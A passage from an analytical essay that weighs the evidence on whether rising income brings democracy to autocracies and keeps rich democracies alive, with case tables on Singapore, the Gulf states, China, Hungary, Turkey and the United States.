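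These were students at one elite university, and both groups had studied from textbooks that the Communist Party approved, so the experiment doesn't show whether Chinese people with more schooling want democracy more or less than those who left early. It does show that an autocracy can use schools to move opinion in its favour, even among very able students with access to the internet. An estimate based on the average effect of schooling since 1870 could therefore be a poor guide to its effect under a government that makes a serious effort to do this.

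### Self-expression values

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel argue that development changes what people want. In Treisman's account of their work, this happens in two stages. Industrialisation first replaces religious and traditional authority with bureaucracy and formal rules, which suit an efficient autocracy quite well. Later, more people have jobs that require judgement and creativity. They come to hold what Inglehart and Welzel call self-expression values (personal autonomy, free choice and political participation) and begin to demand democracy.

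Inglehart and Welzel present considerable evidence that, in recent decades, values changed before regimes did in many countries. We should expect this if values matter, but more schooling or contact with foreign democracies could have changed both values and regimes. They also found that cultural differences persist as countries develop and affect how quickly development leads to democracy. Another weakness of the values explanation is that wanting democracy doesn't give people the power to obtain it. A programmer who is used to making independent decisions at work may resent censorship but still stay at home when the police are on the streets.

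Treisman thinks the changes that help create democracies also protect them. For example, educated and organised citizens are better at noticing when an elected leader is trying to stay in power illegally.

People who work, fight or pay taxes can withhold something a ruler needs. If a government needed nothing from its people, schooling and values could still lead them to demand democracy, but the government would lose much less by ignoring or imprisoning them. Automation might therefore weaken the pressure for democracy that comes from labour and taxation far more than the pressure that comes from schooling and values.

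| Channel | How it would bring democracy | Does it depend on rulers needing people? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory work | Workers organise and strike | Yes, for their work | Unions may depend on the state or want only better pay |
| Mass armies | Rulers offer rights in return for service | Yes, for military service | Rulers can conscript by force, and soldiers lose their power when they go home |
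| Threat of revolt | The rich extend the vote because citizens don't trust their promises | Not directly, but revolt must be possible and repression costly or unreliable | Democracy often redistributes little |
| Taxes on mobile wealth | Owners demand a say in return for paying | Yes, for the owners' taxes | Rulers can bargain with a small group of owners |
| Less fear of expropriation | The rich stop resisting elections | No | The rich should have wanted democracy most when their wealth was easiest to seize |
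| Schooling | People gain the skills and confidence to demand rights | No, although rulers have often wanted skilled workers | Governments choose what schools teach |
| Self-expression values | People come to expect choice in politics as well as at work | No, although these values seem to grow out of creative jobs | People may want democracy without being able to obtain it |

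## How long rich autocracies have lasted

Rich autocracies are rare enough to list by name. One convenient way to define a rich country is by the World Bank's high-income group, which the Bank updates every July. According to Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026), the group now consists of countries with national income per head above $14,375 in 2025. The Bank raises this threshold with inflation, so it represents roughly the same real income every year. The Bank converts incomes at market exchange rates, while Treisman's 2011 dollars adjust for local prices, so the two sets of figures aren't comparable. The threshold is fairly low, at about a sixth of income per head in the United States.

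According to the World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026), six countries moved up an income group in July 2026, none of them into the high-income group, and no country moved down. Russia stayed in the high-income group with a gross national income of $15,960 per person, while China fell $145 short of it.

V-Dem rates 56 members of the group. In the regime types that Nord and colleagues give for the end of 2025, 46 of these are democracies and 10 are autocracies. All 31 of the world's liberal democracies are in the group. Of the ten autocracies, seven are oil or gas exporters: Russia and the six Gulf monarchies. Hong Kong is a Chinese territory. That leaves Singapore and Hungary, and Hungarians voted their ruling party out in April 2026. (Brunei and Macao are also rich and undemocratic, but V-Dem doesn't rate them.)

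The table shows how many years each main case spent in the high-income group as an autocracy. The classification starts in 1987, so it understates how long Singapore and the older oil states have been rich.

| Autocracy | Years in the group, 1987–2025 | Main source of wealth | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait, Qatar, United Arab Emirates | 39 each | Oil and gas | Still autocracies |
| Singapore | 39 | Trade, industry and finance | Still an autocracy |
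| Hong Kong | 39 | Trade and finance | Under British rule until 1997 and Chinese rule since |
| Bahrain | 28 | Oil | Dropped out from 1990 to 2000, still an autocracy |
| Saudi Arabia | 25 | Oil | Dropped out from 1990 to 2003, still an autocracy |
| Oman | 19 | Oil and gas | Still an autocracy |
| Taiwan | 9 | Industry | First direct presidential election in 1996 |
| Equatorial Guinea | 8 | Oil | Became much poorer, still an autocracy |
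| Hungary | About 8 | Industry | The ruling party lost the 2026 election |
| Russia | 6 | Oil and gas | Still an autocracy |
| Venezuela | 1 | Oil | Became much poorer, still an autocracy |

The oil and gas exporters spent a combined 204 years in the group without democratising. By the method used earlier for rich democracies, that is compatible with any democratisation rate up to about 1.5% a year, so the half-life of a rich oil autocracy is probably more than 45 years. Most of these states are neighbouring monarchies protected by the United States, so their 204 years provide less information than 204 independent years would.

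Excluding oil states and Hong Kong leaves 56 years of data from three places. If Hungary counts as an autocracy that has ended, two of the three ended, which gives a rate of 3.6% a year and a half-life of 19 years. If Hungary was a democracy all along, the rate is 2.1% and the half-life 33 years. Even with Hungary included, the data are compatible with rates from about 0.4% to 12% a year, or half-lives from 5 to 160 years. The claim that rich autocracies without oil last "a few decades" therefore rests mostly on evidence from poorer countries.

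### The exceptions that became democracies

Several earlier autocracies had incomes at which we might expect democracy. Treisman notes that military defeat was the immediate cause of democratisation in three of them: Nazi Germany, fascist Italy and Argentina under its generals. Wealth didn't remove Hitler or Mussolini, though it may have helped the new democracies to last.

Spain, South Korea and Taiwan are better evidence because none of them lost a war. Spain democratised after Franco died, and South Korea held a free presidential election in 1987, eight years before it joined the high-income group. The Hoover Institution scores South Korea's freedom at 33 out of 100 in 1974 and 84 in 1995, and Taiwan's at 25 in 1973.

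Taiwan is the clearest case of a rich autocracy democratising without a defeat or a collapse. The ruling party opened up the system in stages over about a decade. China tried to frighten voters before the 1996 presidential election, but President Lee Teng-hui won with 54% of the vote, as the Wilson Quarterly's *Taiwan* recounts. Lee's party had ruled as a dictatorship and stayed in power after introducing free elections, which must have made the change much easier to accept.

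Foreign governments still had some influence in these cases. Spain wanted to join the European Community, which admitted only democracies, and South Korea and Taiwan relied on the United States for their defence. It is hard to say how much this mattered, but Boix found that income had its largest effect when democracies were the dominant powers, which suggests that it did matter.

Hungary is the most recent case. D-Hub's *Breaking the Spell* (2026) reports that, after sixteen years of Viktor Orbán's rule, Péter Magyar's party, Tisza, won 55.3% of the vote and 141 of the 199 seats on a turnout of 79%. That was enough seats to change the constitution, and the party moved quickly to replace Orbán's appointees and rewrite his laws. Carothers (2026), in *How Is Hungary's New Government Doing?*, says the government is rebuilding democracy energetically despite "occasional stumbles". Scheppele (2026),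 in *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?*, thinks undoing Orbán's system will be harder than defeating him was.

Orbán's defeat shows that an elected autocrat in a fairly rich country can lose power in an election. It is weaker evidence that wealth weakens autocracies. Hungary was already a democracy when it first joined the high-income group in 2007, so voters and opposition politicians had experience of free elections. Hungary also belongs to the European Union, which had frozen €16.4 billion in funding for the country.

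All seven of these cases involved defeat or dependence on foreign democracies. A large country with nuclear weapons is much less exposed to either, so the record of Spain and Taiwan may not apply to Russia or China, whatever their incomes.

### Why oil wealth is different

A rentier state gets most of its revenue from a resource such as oil, so it needs little from its citizens' work or taxes. Suppose two governments each spend $10,000 a year per citizen on services. The first raises the money by taxing incomes of $30,000 at a rate of one third. If a general strike halves output, the government loses half its revenue, so it has a strong reason to negotiate. The second earns $15,000 per citizen from oil wells that a few thousand workers can run. It can fund the same services without taxes and have $5,000 per citizen left for the police and the ruling family. A strike by teachers and shopkeepers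 would barely reduce its revenue.

The political scientist Michael Ross, whose work Treisman reviews, argues that oil money lets rulers buy support with cheap petrol and government jobs instead of having to bargain over taxes. Boix adds that oil makes rulers more afraid of sharing power, because whoever wins control of the state also wins control of the oil wells.

None of this seems to have applied before the 1970s. Ross found that until then, oil producers were about as democratic as other countries. International companies controlled much of the world's oil and received a large part of the profit. Then prices soared and governments took over the industry. Treisman thinks the high prices probably caused the takeovers. This timing suggests that oil's effect on democracy depends on who receives the money. It also fits the correlation between income and democracy, which became unreliable after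 1973.

Oil can also prevent the social changes that usually come with wealth. Foreign buyers need the local currency to pay for the oil, which raises the currency's value and makes the country's other exports more expensive. If a shirt costs $8 to make and sells abroad for $9, a 25% rise in the currency increases the cost to $10 and the factory closes. Economists call this Dutch disease. Ross argues that Dutch disease is especially bad for women, because they often find their first paid work outside the home in textile and clothing factories. Treisman finds that people in major oil producers have less education than their incomes would predict, although enrolment has risen.

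He concludes that the Gulf states became rich without modernising, so they don't contradict modernisation theory. The argument has a lot of merit, but it is convenient because it removes most of the world's rich autocracies from the list of counterexamples. It is also testable, because the Gulf monarchies are educating more of their people and trying to build other industries. If they succeed and are still autocracies forty years later, a lack of schools and factories will no longer explain why.

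Researchers disagree about whether oil causes autocracy. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo argued in 2011 that it doesn't. They followed countries over very long periods, compared each with its own past, and found no sign that countries became less democratic as they came to rely more on oil. But if the effect began only when governments took over the wells in the 1970s, as Ross's dating suggests, including earlier decades would weaken the measured effect.

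The Gulf states can't show whether oil makes rich countries autocratic, because their ruling families were in power before the oil money arrived. Jordan and Morocco have little oil and are closed autocracies too, and the only democracy that Nord and colleagues count in the Middle East and North Africa is Israel. Without oil, Kuwait might be a poor autocracy instead of a rich democracy. In that case, oil made existing autocracies rich and may not have made any rich country autocratic. Oil's effect also varies from place to place. Treisman cites research by Thad Dunning which found that oil has never held back democracy in Latin America, and Norway was a democracy long before it struck oil.

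The idea that rulers buy loyalty also implies that their hold on power should weaken when money runs short. Saudi Arabia and Bahrain fell out of the high-income group for more than a decade, and neither democratised. Governments can borrow or spend their savings for a while, so these cases don't disprove the idea. Equatorial Guinea is harder to explain that way, because it is still an autocracy even though its income per head has fallen to $5,890, well under half the high-income line.

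This dispute does not matter much for the discounting argument, because neither side thinks oil wealth brings autocrats down. Ross thinks it protects them, and Haber and Menaldo think it makes little difference to them.

### Singapore

The same party has governed Singapore since 1959. Oil doesn't explain its survival, because Singapore refines and trades oil but has none of its own. Income per head was $81,760 in 2025, higher than in Denmark. Singapore also has most of what the Gulf states are said to lack, including factories, excellent schools, many women in paid work and a government that depends on a productive workforce.

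Singapore is particularly hard to explain with conditional modernisation theory, because it has changed leaders three times at high incomes, in 1990, 2004 and 2024, and is still an autocracy.

Being a city-state doesn't seem a good reason to exclude Singapore. Other rich places with small populations, such as Luxembourg, Malta and Iceland, are democracies, and we might even expect democracy to be easier to organise in a small country.

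A better defence of the theory is that Singapore is only mildly autocratic. Opposition parties win seats, and the government relies more on restrictive laws and unfair advantages over its rivals than on violence. Such a regime gives people less to rebel against and could become a democracy without much upheaval. But observers could have said the same thirty years ago, and Singapore is still autocratic.

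If rich autocracies without oil fell at 5% a year, a half-life of about fourteen years, any particular one would have about a 14% chance of lasting 39 years, as Singapore has. At 10% a year, a half-life of about seven years, the chance would be about 2%. Singapore is therefore hard to reconcile with the higher rate but not with the lower one. It is also a single case that stands out because it survived, and the longest survivor of any group will look unusually durable. Singapore does show that an autocracy can be rich, well educated and short of natural resources for two generations without democratising.

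Hong Kong is less informative because its residents have never been able to choose their own system of government. Britain and then China had the final say. Nord and colleagues list its government among the worst offenders for media censorship in the past decade. Hong Kong's wealth didn't prevent the censorship, but there was no reason to expect the wealth of 7.5 million people to change the politics of a country of 1.4 billion.

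### China and the forecasts that it would democratise

In *The Short March*, the Stanford economist Henry Rowen (1996) asked when China would become a democracy and answered "around the year 2015." In *The Growth of Freedoms in China*, Rowen (2001) described this forecast more weakly, as a prediction that Freedom House would rate China at least "Partly Free" by 2015.

The best-known version is Rowen's *When Will the Chinese People Be Free?* (2007), which presented a statistical model in which China would reach Freedom House's Partly Free category by 2015 and its Free category by 2025. The forecast depended on continued growth in both the economy and education. In a summary of the article, the condition is growth like that of "recent years", and the prediction is that China would belong to "the Free nations of the earth" by 2025. Rowen repeated this conditional forecast in *China is Moving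 Towards Democracy* (2010).

All these forecasts failed. Freedom House rated China Not Free in 2015 and still does, and V-Dem classes it as a closed autocracy. Growth slowed after 2007, so China didn't strictly meet Rowen's condition. But its income still rose enormously, and most people who doubted the forecast did so for reasons other than expecting slower growth.

Rowen based his forecast on the observation, quoted in the Chicago Tribune, that in 2005 every country with an income above $8,000 per head, excluding oil states, was at least Partly Free, and all of them except Singapore were Free. This pattern described countries that were already rich, so it couldn't show what would happen to an autocracy that crossed $8,000. The same pattern would appear if wealth merely protected democracies that had arisen for other reasons, or if old institutions had produced both wealth and democracy.

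Other scholars were more cautious at the time, and so far they have been right. Pei, in *How Will China Democratize?*, thought it premature to name a date and warned against underestimating the Communist Party's skill at keeping power. Herscovitch (2013), in *Accountable Authoritarianism*, argued that China would remain undemocratic. Chin (2017), in *The Longest March*, reran Rowen's model and concluded that democratisation was not imminent.

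Still, one failed forecast shouldn't change anyone's view of modernisation theory much. Suppose China had a 50% chance of democratising by 2025 if modernisation theory is right, and a 10% chance if a rival theory is right. (Both numbers are invented.) China's remaining autocratic was then 50% likely under modernisation theory and 90% likely under the rival, which shifts the odds towards the rival by a factor of 1.8. Someone who initially thought the two theories equally likely would now give modernisation theory a 36% chance. The failed forecast counts much more heavily against people who were confident of a date.

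China's income is also less exceptional than its technology might suggest. HumanProgress' *China Nearly Enters the World Bank’s High-Income Group* puts it at $14,230 per head in 2025. In 2024, China was $275 short of the World Bank's high-income threshold, according to The Daily Star's *China on track to reach high-income status in one to two years* (2026). An economist quoted in the South China Morning Post's *China has yet to join the ‘rich country’ club* expected China to cross the threshold by 2025 or 2026 at the latest. It did not do so in 2025, and the World Bank will publish the 2026 figures in July 2027.

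Crossing the line by a few dollars will add China to the list of rich autocracies, with about six times as many people as the present ten combined, but it will not change Chinese politics. China is further from Treisman's $25,000. Even growth of 5% a year since 2016 would have taken it to no more than about $23,000 in 2025.

China has moved away from democracy as it has become richer. The 2024 post *China-AI forecasts* describes how Xi Jinping removed the limit on presidential terms, shifted policymaking to working groups he controls more closely, and used corruption investigations against senior rivals. Since the 2022 party congress, nobody from the rival faction has sat on the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top body. The party also needs less open violence than it once did. Chatham House's *China’s ‘smart authoritarianism’ has upended ideas about autocracies’ limitations* (2025)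 describes methods such as slowing access to unwelcome information, burying it in other material, and using facial recognition to monitor people.

If Treisman is right about leaders, Rowen was mistaken to forecast a specific year. Xi, who is 73, has been in power since 2012. *China-AI forecasts* likewise considers major reform unlikely while Xi lives but reasonably possible afterwards. It notes that debate ranged very widely after Mao died, and expects a large middle class and many business owners to press for the rule of law. China's earlier successions, in 2002 and 2012, changed little, but the country was much poorer then. The next succession will be a better test of modernisation theory than Rowen's dates of 2015 and 2025 were.

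### Why there are so few

*China-AI forecasts* counts 53 rich countries and territories, leaving out oil states and microstates, and finds that only Singapore and Hong Kong aren't democracies. V-Dem's data for 2025 include 49 rich places, not counting Russia and the Gulf monarchies, and the only autocracies are Singapore, Hong Kong and Hungary.

There are three obvious explanations:

1. Autocracies democratise as they develop, so few are left by the time they would be rich.
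2. Autocracies stall at middle incomes and never become rich.
3. Democracies grow faster, so they reach high incomes first.

Only the first explanation supports the discounting argument. The second could even support the opposite conclusion. If autocracies are rare among rich countries because they can't innovate, and AI did the innovating for them, they could become rich and there would be no reason to expect them to fall.

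The third explanation is the weakest. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that democracy adds 20% to income, which an autocracy growing at 3% a year would make up in about six years. So democracies' faster growth might explain why an autocracy becomes rich a little later, but not why almost none become rich at all.

The second has a plausible mechanism. According to *China-AI forecasts*, a poor country can grow quickly by moving people into cities and building factories with existing technology. This requires only basic order and high savings, and elites can keep their monopolies. To become rich, the country has to let new firms develop better products and drive old ones out of business. An autocrat has reasons to prevent this, because layoffs at state firms may cause unrest and a successful entrepreneur may become a rival. The post cites China's treatment of Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba,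 as an example. It also cautions that causes are very hard to establish here and that readers should treat such arguments with some skepticism.

The historical record only partly supports this. The post counts only four places without oil wealth that went from low to high income in the past seventy years, namely South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Hong Kong. It includes Singapore tentatively and mistakenly describes it as having a lot of oil. All four achieved most of their early growth without democracy. Even if autocracies usually stop growing before they become rich, poor democracies usually do too.

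The post also says that Taiwan and South Korea democratised at about half of China's present income. That can't be right for Taiwan on the World Bank's measure, since Taiwan was already above the high-income line in 1987 and China was still below it in 2025. Taiwan therefore shows that an autocracy can reach the high-income group without oil and democratise afterwards.

Looking at which countries have joined the group is more useful. Of the present members that V-Dem rates and that don't depend on oil or gas, 19 first joined in 1990 or later. Eighteen of them were democracies when they joined, though all but Costa Rica had been under autocratic rule at the end of 1973. The other, Seychelles, may not have been a democracy when it joined in 2014, because the party that had ruled since 1977 was still in power. The opposition won the presidency in 2020, and V-Dem now classes the country as a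 liberal democracy.

So the usual route has been to democratise at a middle income and become rich later. The first explanation predicts this, but 11 of the 17 countries fit the second at least as well. They were communist, their regimes fell after a long period of economic stagnation, and they became rich only after democratising. An American invasion removed the dictator of Panama, another of the 17. South Korea fits the first explanation much better, because its economy was booming when its autocracy ended. So do Spain and Taiwan, which aren't among the 17 because they were already in the group by 1987.

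Both processes therefore seem to have occurred. Few countries clearly democratised because they were developing successfully, and most of them were American allies.

China's recent record on innovation suggests that autocracies need not stall. Chatham House notes that twenty years ago few observers expected China to compete with the United States in technology. The political scientist Samuel Huntington had described a "king's dilemma", in which a ruler must either keep tight control and stifle growth or loosen control and risk losing power. China's leaders took a middle course by investing heavily in education, letting scientists and business people travel, and allowing private firms and universities some freedom under party supervision. In 2025 China entered the top ten of the Global Innovation Index, ahead of France, Germany and Japan, and companies around the world now use Chinese AI models.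 *China-AI forecasts* described it as very unlikely that China could seriously challenge American AI firms without political reform. That assessment already looks too pessimistic about China.

But a country can be innovative without being rich. It can lead the world in electric cars and batteries while most of its workers remain far less productive than Germans. HumanProgress points out that China spends a larger share of its GDP on research than many European countries, but still produces much less per hour of work than high-income countries. Chatham House also mentions China's weak property market, heavy debts and ageing population.

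The next few years should help distinguish between the explanations. China, Kazakhstan, Mexico and Serbia all had incomes between $13,400 and $14,300 in 2025, and V-Dem classes all four as autocracies, although Mexico is close to the threshold for democracy. Türkiye, another autocracy, was above the line at $16,300, but the World Bank keeps it in the income group below because high inflation makes the figure unreliable. Only Kazakhstan depends mainly on oil. If most of these countries stay just short of the line, the second explanation will look stronger. If they cross it and stay autocratic for decades, neither the first nor the second explanation will have held up, and rich autocracies will have been rare mainly because few autocracies had yet had time to become rich.

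## Whether rich democracies still survive

The discounting argument also needs rich democracies to last. The best-known evidence that they do is that no democracy richer than Argentina in 1975 broke down between 1950 and 1990. In 2011, analysts at the investment bank Renaissance Capital turned that pattern into a forecast. *Study Links Money, Democracy* (Kuvshinova, 2011) reports that they examined 150 countries over 60 years and found that no democracy had fallen with an income above $10,000 per head (in 2005 dollars). They concluded that democracy above that level was "eternal". They counted 45 countries as safe, including Mexico and many in Eastern Europe, while Turkey was just below the threshold at $9,910.

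### Turkey crosses the line

Turkey soon passed $10,000, and its democracy broke down anyway. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan had led the country since 2003 and won repeated elections. After a failed coup against him in July 2016, he cracked down on the opposition, universities, the media and civil society. Within two years, he had turned a mostly ceremonial presidency into a powerful office designed for himself (Brownlee and Miao, *Why Democracies Survive*, 2022). Turkey never stopped holding elections, so observers disagree about when its democracy ended. The Lexical Index dates the end to 2018.

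By then Turkey's income was $19,000 in 2011 dollars, well above the forecast's threshold of about $11,500, adjusted for American inflation. But how rich Turkey was depends on the measure. Brownlee and Miao put its income 70% above Argentina's 1975 level when adjusting for local prices, but only 23% above it in constant 2010 US dollars.

Other parts of the forecast also did badly. Nord and colleagues class Mexico as an autocracy since 2024, though only barely. The analysts also said they wouldn't be surprised by a fully competitive presidential election in Russia in 2018. Vladimir Putin won with about 77% of the vote after the authorities barred his best-known opponent from standing.

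So "eternal" was wrong. But wealth could still make breakdowns rare, and several researchers have tried to estimate how rare.

### Treisman's estimates

Treisman (2023) concluded in *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?* that the recent rate of democratic decline is not historically unusual, and that a breakdown in the United States is extremely unlikely. He used survival models to estimate a democracy's chance of breaking down in a given year from characteristics including its income, its growth rate, its age, how often its democracy had failed before and how democratic its neighbours were.

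*Is democracy in danger?* (Treisman 2021), a draft of the same article, gives the estimates for five measures of democracy. Doubling a country's income was associated with a 20% to 35% lower yearly risk of breakdown, though the result for V-Dem's measure of liberal democracy was too imprecise to rule out chance. Fast growth was also associated with lower risk on every measure, and long experience of democracy on four of the five.

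The table gives his yearly estimates for a country like the United States, using his latest data, which ended between 2018 and 2020. The last two columns extend these estimates, assuming the risk stays constant.

| What counts as a breakdown | Risk per year | Risk over 20 years | Risk over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom House no longer rates the country "Free" | 0.6% | 11% | 45% |
| V-Dem no longer classes it as a democracy | 0.07% | 1.4% | 7% |
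| Its Polity score falls below the threshold | 0.04% | 0.8% | 4% |
| It fails the Lexical Index's test of elections | 0.00002% | 0.0004% | 0.002% |

The largest estimate is 30,000 times the smallest. Treisman warns against taking the exact numbers too seriously and thinks they are more useful for comparisons. On the Polity measure, democracy in Germany in 1932 was 115 times as likely to break down as in the United States in 2018. The American economy would have to shrink by about 62% for the country's risk to reach Chile's in 1972.

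Chile's estimated risk in 1972 was only 11%, yet the army overthrew its government the following year. The models estimate risk from a country's income and history. They have no data on whether its generals are planning a coup or its president intends to ignore the courts, so the estimate can be low even when a serious crisis is already under way.

Treisman also tested how well such models predict breakdowns. He fitted simpler ones to data up to 1999, using only income and state capacity (how effectively a government can administer the country), and then predicted the number of breakdowns between 2000 and 2018. He predicted 22 on Polity's measure (the actual number was 22), 24 on Freedom House's (22) and 30 on the Lexical Index (31). On V-Dem's measure, the model predicted 19 breakdowns and there were 40. Adding growth and democratic history raised that prediction to 46.

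Three of the four predictions were good, which suggests that many recent breakdowns happened because the democracies created after the Cold War were poorer and weaker than the older ones. The predictions are much weaker evidence about rich democracies, because most breakdowns happened elsewhere. On Polity's measure, 73% of all breakdowns were in countries with incomes below $10,000 that had been democratic for less than 20 years, so a model could badly underestimate the risk in rich countries and still get the total number of breakdowns about right.

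Treisman finds that, excluding foreign occupations, no democracy with an income above about $26,000 has failed. The older research put this threshold at roughly $13,000 in the same dollars. It rose because Malaysia (at $22,000, on Polity's measure), Turkey and Hungary all passed the old threshold and then broke down on at least one measure. The new threshold is also just the income of the richest democracy to fail so far, so it could easily rise again.

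### Brownlee and Miao, and their critics

Brownlee and Miao studied 235 periods of democracy between 1920 and 2019, using income figures that exclude oil and similar resources. They estimated that a democracy with an income of $5,000 per head (in 2017 dollars) has a 60% chance of lasting another 20 years, compared with 75% at $10,000 and 97% at $20,000.

Those figures correspond to yearly risks of about 2.5%, 1.4% and 0.15%. Each doubling of income therefore lowers the risk by a little over one percentage point, and at that rate the risk reaches zero at about $22,000 and is negative above it. The model fits a straight line, as Treisman's 20-year regressions did, so the 97% is not good evidence that democracies at $30,000 are invulnerable.

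They also found that since 2000 the yearly risk of a military coup has dropped by 0.9 percentage points, while the risk of a takeover by an elected leader has risen by 0.6 points. Overall, democracies were slightly safer than before. Of 30 cases in which a democracy's V-Dem score fell by at least 0.1 between 2000 and 2019, only eight ended in breakdown.

Mounk (2022), in *The Danger is Real*, objected that many of the 22 survivors were still under attack. Hungary, Poland, India, Brazil and the United States all counted as survivors, although nobody yet knew how their troubles would end, so the objection is fair.

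The survival rate also varies widely between studies. *Questioning Backsliding* (Bermeo 2022) compares Brownlee and Miao's rate of 71% with Vanessa Boese and colleagues' 23%. In the 2026 data from Nord and colleagues, 28 of the countries now in decline started out as democracies, and 13 of them (46%) still are. Eight of those 13 are in the early stages of decline, so that rate may fall. A survival rate can be high simply because researchers stopped tracking the countries early.

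In *The Value of “Tyrannophobia”*, Ginsburg (2022) accepted that wealth protects democracies from collapse but thought erosion was the real concern. He added that fear of tyranny may help democracies survive. If it does, their good survival record is no reason to stop worrying about tyranny, because that fear is part of why they survived.

In *A Quiet Consensus*, their reply to critics, Brownlee and Miao (2022) noted that the critics mostly agreed with them about the endurance of wealthy democracies, and said the objections did not change their basic conclusions.

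Mounk doubted that Hungary's opposition could still win an election, but four years later, in April 2026, it won a large majority. Brazil and Poland also voted out the governments that had worried him. But V-Dem classes India as an autocracy, and democracy in the United States has declined a good deal further. Brownlee and Miao were right that competitive elections are hard to abolish, and Mounk was right that it was too early to list the United States as a recovery.

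### Counting countries and counting people

Nord and colleagues' findings are much gloomier. They count 44 countries that were becoming more autocratic at the end of 2025 and 18 that were becoming more democratic. The 44 have 3.4 billion people, or 41% of the world's population, which equals the highest share in their data for the past 50 years.

A country is listed if a series of small declines lowers its score on V-Dem's 0-to-1 index of electoral democracy by more than 0.1 in total. A listed country may still be a democracy, and 16 of the 44 were already autocracies when their decline began. India accounts for more than two fifths of the 3.4 billion people. Only nine of the 44 are high-income countries that were democracies when their decline began: Croatia, Greece, Hungary, Italy, Romania, Slovakia, Slovenia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

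Weighting by population can reverse the direction of a trend. In a hypothetical group of ten countries, all start with a score of 0.50. One, with 910 million people, falls to 0.30, while the other nine, with 10 million each, rise to 0.55. The unweighted average rises to 0.525, but the population-weighted average falls to 0.32.

Democracy has declined more for the average person than for the average country. According to Nord and colleagues, the average country's democracy score is 10% below its 2012 peak and back to its 1995 level. The average person's score is 30% below its 2003 peak and back to its 1978 level.

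Nord and colleagues prefer the second figure because they don't think progress in the Seychelles makes up for decline in India. Treisman (2024), in *Psychological Biases and Democratic Anxiety*, answers that countries should count equally if the aim is to study trends among countries. He is right when the question is whether wealth protects democracy, because each country is a separate test. But equal counting gives a democratic breakdown in the United States the same weight as one in Iceland. If Boix is right that great powers affect how other countries are governed, the American breakdown would do far more damage.

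### Can we trust the experts' scores?

V-Dem relies heavily on expert judgement, and the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng have asked whether those experts have become harsher. *Global Challenges to Democracy* calls this concern "time-varying coder bias". An expert who regularly reads that democracy is dying might give a lower score today for behaviour that would not have lowered the score in 1995.

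Little and Meng looked instead at indicators that depend less on judgement. As Treisman summarises their findings, governments lose elections about as often as they used to, and those that win don't win by larger margins. Opposition parties can compete about as often as they could 10 or 20 years ago, and leaders have not become better at evading term limits. Governments imprison many more journalists than in the mid-2000s, but fewer journalists are murdered for their work. When Little and Meng weighted countries by population, their indicators declined somewhat, entirely because of China and India.

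These facts make a worldwide collapse of elections hard to believe. But they would not reflect most of the recent American decline, which was in Congress's control of the president, civil rights and freedom of expression rather than in elections. They also don't prove that the experts are biased, because a real decline in the courts or the press would produce the same gap between the two kinds of evidence.

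Both sides can cite Hungary's 2026 election as evidence. V-Dem's experts may have rated the country too harshly, or its elections may have been seriously unfair but still winnable for the opposition. Regimes that hold real but unfair elections are often short-lived. Brownlee and Miao cite work by Christopher Carothers, who followed 35 of them. By 2018 more than half had become democracies, and less than a fifth had come under one-man rule.

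### Four rich democracies under pressure

The table compares four recent cases with Turkey. The incomes are in 2011 dollars.

| Country | Income per head | Main threat | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | $19,000 (2018) | Elected leader took control step by step | Broke down, still an autocracy |
| Hungary | $26,000 (2018) | Elected leader took control step by step | Broke down according to V-Dem, but not on the Lexical Index; ruling party lost in 2026 |
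| Poland | $25,000 (2016) | Elected government weakened courts and media | Stayed a democracy; ruling party lost in 2023 |
| South Korea | About $38,000 (2018) | President declared martial law | Attempt failed within hours |
| United States | $55,000 (2018) | President concentrated power | Still a democracy according to V-Dem, but not Polity |

Hungary was a liberal democracy when Viktor Orbán took office in 2010. His government removed checks on its own power, restricted the press and interfered with elections. Hungary's score on V-Dem's liberal democracy index fell by 0.45 between 2009 and 2025, the largest drop of any country now in decline. Hungary remains the clearest case of a high-income democracy breaking down since 1990, although the 2026 election suggests the breakdown was temporary.

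Poland's Law and Justice party followed a similar course from 2015 but got less far. It lost power in 2023 to a broad coalition led by Donald Tusk. Nord and colleagues report that Poland's score has risen by 0.23 since 2022 but is still below its 2015 level, because the new government has found some of Law and Justice's changes hard to undo.

In South Korea the threat came all at once, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024 and sent soldiers to the parliament. Enough lawmakers got inside to vote the decree down within hours. The parliament then impeached Yoon, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025. Nord and colleagues class South Korea as a liberal democracy at the end of 2025. This is about as good a result as anyone could hope for, but the country's wealth did not deter Yoon from trying, and the result depended partly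 on soldiers who didn't use enough force to stop the vote.

The United States is the richest of the five and the hardest to classify. Nord and colleagues find that American democracy is back at its 1965 level. They count only six larger one-year declines anywhere since 2000. Five followed military coups, and the sixth came when Tunisia's president seized power. They no longer class the United States as a liberal democracy, a status it had held for over 50 years. But they mark it as a borderline case, because given measurement error it could still belong in that category.

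If Polity's score is right, American democracy has already broken down, which Treisman's model gave a 1 in 2,500 chance of happening in a given year. If V-Dem's is right, American democracy has declined a long way without breaking down. In a talk summarised in Stanford FSI's *The Global Democratic Decline Revisited*, Treisman had called the odds of an American breakdown extremely low but thought a decline in the quality of its democracy quite plausible.

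### Inequality

Average income doesn't measure inequality, which may also affect whether rich democracies survive. Eli Rau and Susan Stokes (2025) found that income inequality was one of the strongest predictors of democratic erosion across countries this century. Even wealthy and long-established democracies were at risk if they were very unequal. Stokes (2026), in *为什么民选领导人颠覆民主* (a Chinese translation of an essay on why elected leaders subvert democracy), argues that globalisation, changes in party systems and above all growing inequality created an opportunity for right-wing nationalists in rich democracies and left-wing populists in poorer countries.

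AFT's *Economic Inequality Threatens Democracy* points out that the older evidence for the safety of rich democracies comes from the era of coups. Wealth might prevent coups without stopping elected leaders from dismantling democracy. Treisman tested this by analyzing the two kinds of breakdown separately, and found that higher income went with a lower risk of each on both the Polity and Lexical measures. So wealth seems to give some protection against breakdown by elected leaders too, though Turkey and Hungary show its limits.

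Unlike Rau and Stokes, Treisman found that inequality, before or after taxes, did not predict breakdown on any measure. The two findings are compatible because he was predicting whether a country fell below a threshold, while they were predicting erosion. Inequality could have contributed to all the erosion in the United States since 2016 without that erosion counting as a breakdown in most of Treisman's data. His inequality estimates also use far fewer observations than his main results, so they could miss a moderate effect.

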